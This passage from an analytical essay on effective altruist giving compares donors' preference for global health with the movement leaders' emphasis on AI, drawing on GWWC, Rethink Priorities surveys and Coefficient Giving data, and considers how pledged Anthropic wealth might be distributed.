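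GWWC says the delay gives donors more confidence that their money will do a lot of good on a broad range of worldviews. It also points those who want faster grants to the Transformative AI Fund and two other funds it has not yet evaluated. That is a fair answer for donors who follow the field closely, but the Risks and Resilience Fund is largely for people who don't.

GWWC can better defend its general decision not to rank causes. A ranking would need estimates of how much good AI safety grants do, and hardly anybody publishes them. GWWC would have to rely on its own judgement, on a question where informed people disagree by orders of magnitude. The lack of evidence doesn't make the causes equal, so GWWC could say more plainly that its list is not a judgement of how they compare.

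Donors still have to decide how to divide their money. When Giving What We Can (2025) asked its staff where they were giving, James Rayton said he had no settled view on which cause carries the greatest moral weight, "so I hedge". He gave 40% to GiveWell's All Grants Fund and 10% each to the Animal Welfare Fund, the Risks and Resilience Fund, the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to people in poverty), GWWC itself and a climate fund run by Founders Pledge.

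Hedging like this lowers the risk that all of a donor's money goes to the wrong cause, but it doesn't maximise the good the donor can expect to do. One person's gifts are usually too small to use up the best opportunities in any cause, so the last dollar should go to the same place as the first. Rayton didn't claim that his split maximised expected good, and said that global health got the largest share because he has the most motivation and experience there.

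## Why donors' choices differ from the AI focus of the movement's leaders

Half of Rayton's money went to fight disease and poverty, close to the 45% that pledgers gave to global health in 2023–2024. The leaders of several other effective altruist organisations put more emphasis on AI.

### What the leaders prioritise

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has shifted furthest toward AI. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept covering other causes. It now does little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, though its old articles remain online and its job board still lists some other jobs. It first said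 AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. In 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argued that the movement should take on helping society through the arrival of AGI. Besides AI safety research, this would include neglected problems such as AI-assisted coups and the welfare of AI systems. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on problems outside the traditional causes, rising to 30% or more. Work on global health and animal welfare would continue, and he thought GWWC in particular should focus on growth.

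The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, promotes general principles rather than a single cause. But its chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that he expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause. At the EA Global conferences in 2023, 64% of the main-stage content about particular causes dealt with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and 21% with global health and development. CEA kept to its principles-first approach in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), its report on 2025. In 2025, Robinson also recommended GiveWell in the *New York Times* as a way to counteract the American aid cuts.

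The most direct figures on how leaders would divide the money come from a Rethink Priorities survey of 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who lead community-building work. On average, they would give AI 26.8% of the movement's financial resources over the next five years, global health 15.7% and farm animal welfare 14.7%. Answers varied widely, from about 5% to 45% for AI and from about 5% to 40% for global health. The group leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas. In a similar survey in 2019, AI's share was about the same and global health's was about 11%.

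The organisers chose attendees partly for their work on funding and on the movement's public image, so the attendees may not represent leaders in general. Robinson also saw a risk of circularity, because CEA could cite such surveys as a reason to emphasise existential risk and then invite more people who work on it to the next forum.

### What other members think

Members as a whole are more evenly split between AI risk and global health. Of the about 1,850 people who rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities also runs, 35% rated AI risk a top priority and 30% rated global health and poverty a top priority. About 70% put each cause at or near the top. Global health dominated the early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, but AI has caught up.

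In both surveys, respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. "Longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the long-term future, included global catastrophic risks here:

| | Longtermist causes | Near-term causes that help people |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders at the forum | 45.2% | 22.6% |
| Highly engaged survey respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Less engaged survey respondents | 29.7% | 45.8% |

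These survey answers are opinions about how the whole movement should use its resources. Each respondent counts once, whether they give $50 a year or $5 million, and Rethink Priorities has not directly asked since 2020 how much people donate. A respondent could also think the movement should spend more on AI and still give all their own money to bed nets.

Coefficient Giving complicates the contrast between leaders who favour AI and donors who favour health. In 2025 it gave about half its money to catastrophic risks, but the 35% it gave to global health was well above the share that the leaders at the forum wanted for all work to help people in the near term. It also gave more than twenty times as much money to global health as GWWC's pledgers did in an average year.

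### Explanations for the gap

Members who joined when GWWC's pledge was a promise to fight poverty are too few to explain much of pledgers' giving to global health. GWWC had only about 1,000 members when it dropped that wording, less than a tenth of today's total. If 28% of them still record donations and give the average $8,500 a year, they provide about $2.4 million, or 7% of pledgers' recorded donations. Even if all of that went to global health, it would be about a sixth of what pledgers give to the cause. Early members may earn more than recent ones, but they would have to give several times the average to account for most of the money.

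Health charities can also offer donors measured results that an independent evaluator has checked. Outside Coefficient Giving, half of the money moved in 2025 went through GiveWell, while hardly anybody evaluates AI charities for the public. The EA Survey is consistent with this explanation, since respondents who were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects, or with a higher chance of achieving nothing, tended to rate AI higher and global health lower. It is unclear whether donors prefer health because good evaluators exist, or the evaluators exist because donors already wanted to give to health.

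People who worry about AI may work on it instead of giving money. Leaders at the forum thought, on average, that gaining one person with the potential of a typical junior hire was worth about $2 million to the movement. A pledger who gave $8,500 a year would take about 240 years to give that much. Several respondents found the question difficult, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the high estimate helps explain why leaders talk so much about careers.

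Donation records don't include work of this kind or some of the money spent on AI. In 2025, one AI safety researcher gave $129,000, more than his income that year, to politicians and other political work on AI safety, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Transformer covers AI and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Moore's figures would miss gifts to political campaigns. But people who work on AI can also donate, and GWWC's cause shares don't separate pledgers by occupation, so they don't show whether AI workers give less than other pledgers or give to other causes.

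Some donors may leave AI to large funders. That would be reasonable, since Coefficient Giving supplies about five sixths of the money for catastrophic risks, but there is little direct evidence that donors think this way. Coefficient Giving is also one of the largest funders of global health, so a donor who avoided causes with a large funder would have some reason to hesitate to fund bed nets too.

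The best-supported explanation is that the most engaged people are a minority of donors. Engagement predicted survey respondents' priorities better than their age, their gender or how long they had been involved. About 35,000 identified donors gave through GiveWell in 2025, 19 times the number of people who rated causes in the survey, and many of these donors may never have considered AI as an alternative.

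This explanation is less certain for GWWC's own pledgers, because promising a tenth of one's income is itself a sign of engagement. Still, most of them don't pledge at the movement's conferences. CEA counted 151 new 10% Pledges at its events in 2025, about one in seven of that year's total. A few dozen people also give so much of GWWC's recorded money that their views could matter more than everyone else's.

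### Whether individual donors should move towards AI

80,000 Hours argues that people have a limited time to influence AGI before governments and companies settle on laws and norms, and that too few people are working on the risks. Its argument is about careers, but it also applies to donations, because a grant that arrives after the important decisions may achieve very little. MacAskill agrees that AI progress is very fast, but he sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years. He also warns that the neglected areas he wants to promote have few organisations that could put new people to work, which also limits how much money those areas could use well.

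Independence is a better argument for small donors in particular. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of AI safety funding, and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Some groups also turn down industry money. METR, which evaluates the safety of AI models, doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives because it wants to stay impartial. Donors with no industry ties can fund such work without that conflict.

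Other groups may struggle to get money from large funders. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because "they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Coefficient Giving could also have turned PauseAI US down because it doubted that the campaign would work. A donor who disagrees with that judgement can probably achieve more by funding the campaign than by adding to a grant that Coefficient Giving would have made anyway.

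The main argument for continuing to give to global health is that proven programmes still need money. Singer told Pollard that AI wealth offered "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. One counterargument is that Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 will fill many of the best funding gaps, but that money is a one-off and only about a fifteenth of what the United States used to budget for global health each year.

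AI grants are also hard for outsiders to judge, and GWWC currently recommends no AI fund that will continue making grants. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's staff used their money to improve their own industry, because they are experts in it. By the same reasoning, a nurse who gives 10% of her salary has little basis for choosing between AI grants. She could let a grantmaker choose, but if the grantmaker thinks much as Coefficient Giving does, her donation does little to make AI funding less dependent on Coefficient Giving's views.

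Third, much more money may be coming. MacAskill expects new donations worth billions of dollars from people whose shares in AI companies have risen in value. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that this is a reason to give sooner. If a lot of new money reaches a charity next year, an individual's dollar will do more there now. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* (2026), by the manager of a global health fund, predicts that funding will become easier to get in every cause.

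The effect would probably be larger for AI, because the field is small. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the rising value of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. A tenth of that would be about six times all the money moved to reducing catastrophic risks in 2025, but only a quarter of the former American budget for global health. Donors who care about both causes therefore have some reason to fund AI work now and health later, if they can find AI projects worth funding.

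The case for moving donations towards AI is strong for people who know the field well enough to find small or independent projects, but many pledgers do not. The case is much weaker for those who would be giving to a fund they cannot assess.

### Anthropic's money

Much of the expected money is in Anthropic shares. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, remembers that he and Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, discussed as doctoral students which charities do the most good. Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell have publicly taken the 10% Pledge. Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

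The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based that figure on the price investors had last paid in a private sale. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, at a price that raised the pledge's value to $112 billion. The other large sums are also in shares, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*:

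| | Estimated value | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding; founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving the money away |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $53 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |

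(The estimates use slightly different share prices, from $83 to $95.)

The founders have not decided who will receive their money, and the company's filing describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable. The Public Benefit Fund can support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Much of its money could therefore go to causes that GWWC does not cover, such as helping workers who lose income because of AI.

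Anthropic's own commitments so far have little to do with the charities GWWC recommends. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local recipients. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the group can use this money for public education and policy work but not to influence any candidate's election.

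By March 2026, employees had donated $401,250 directly to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) calls the scale of this giving unusual.

Where the rest will go is still uncertain. Transformer expects AI safety groups to benefit most if their work makes Anthropic look responsible, and campaigns to stop AI development to get little. Donors who rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving could still send a lot of money to global health. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, which suggests some continued interest in the movement. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

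The founders might also not give the money they promised. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, points out that people's values can change once they become rich. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, says very rich people often give little at first, but thinks the founders will eventually keep their promises.

Even one per cent of what Anthropic employees have pledged would be $230 million, nearly three times what all of GWWC's donors record in a year. But GWWC's breakdown of pledge donations by cause might hardly change. Whitfield's exclusions would probably remove Amodei and Clark if they reported large gifts, along with any money paid into donor-advised funds, which many Anthropic employees are likely to use.
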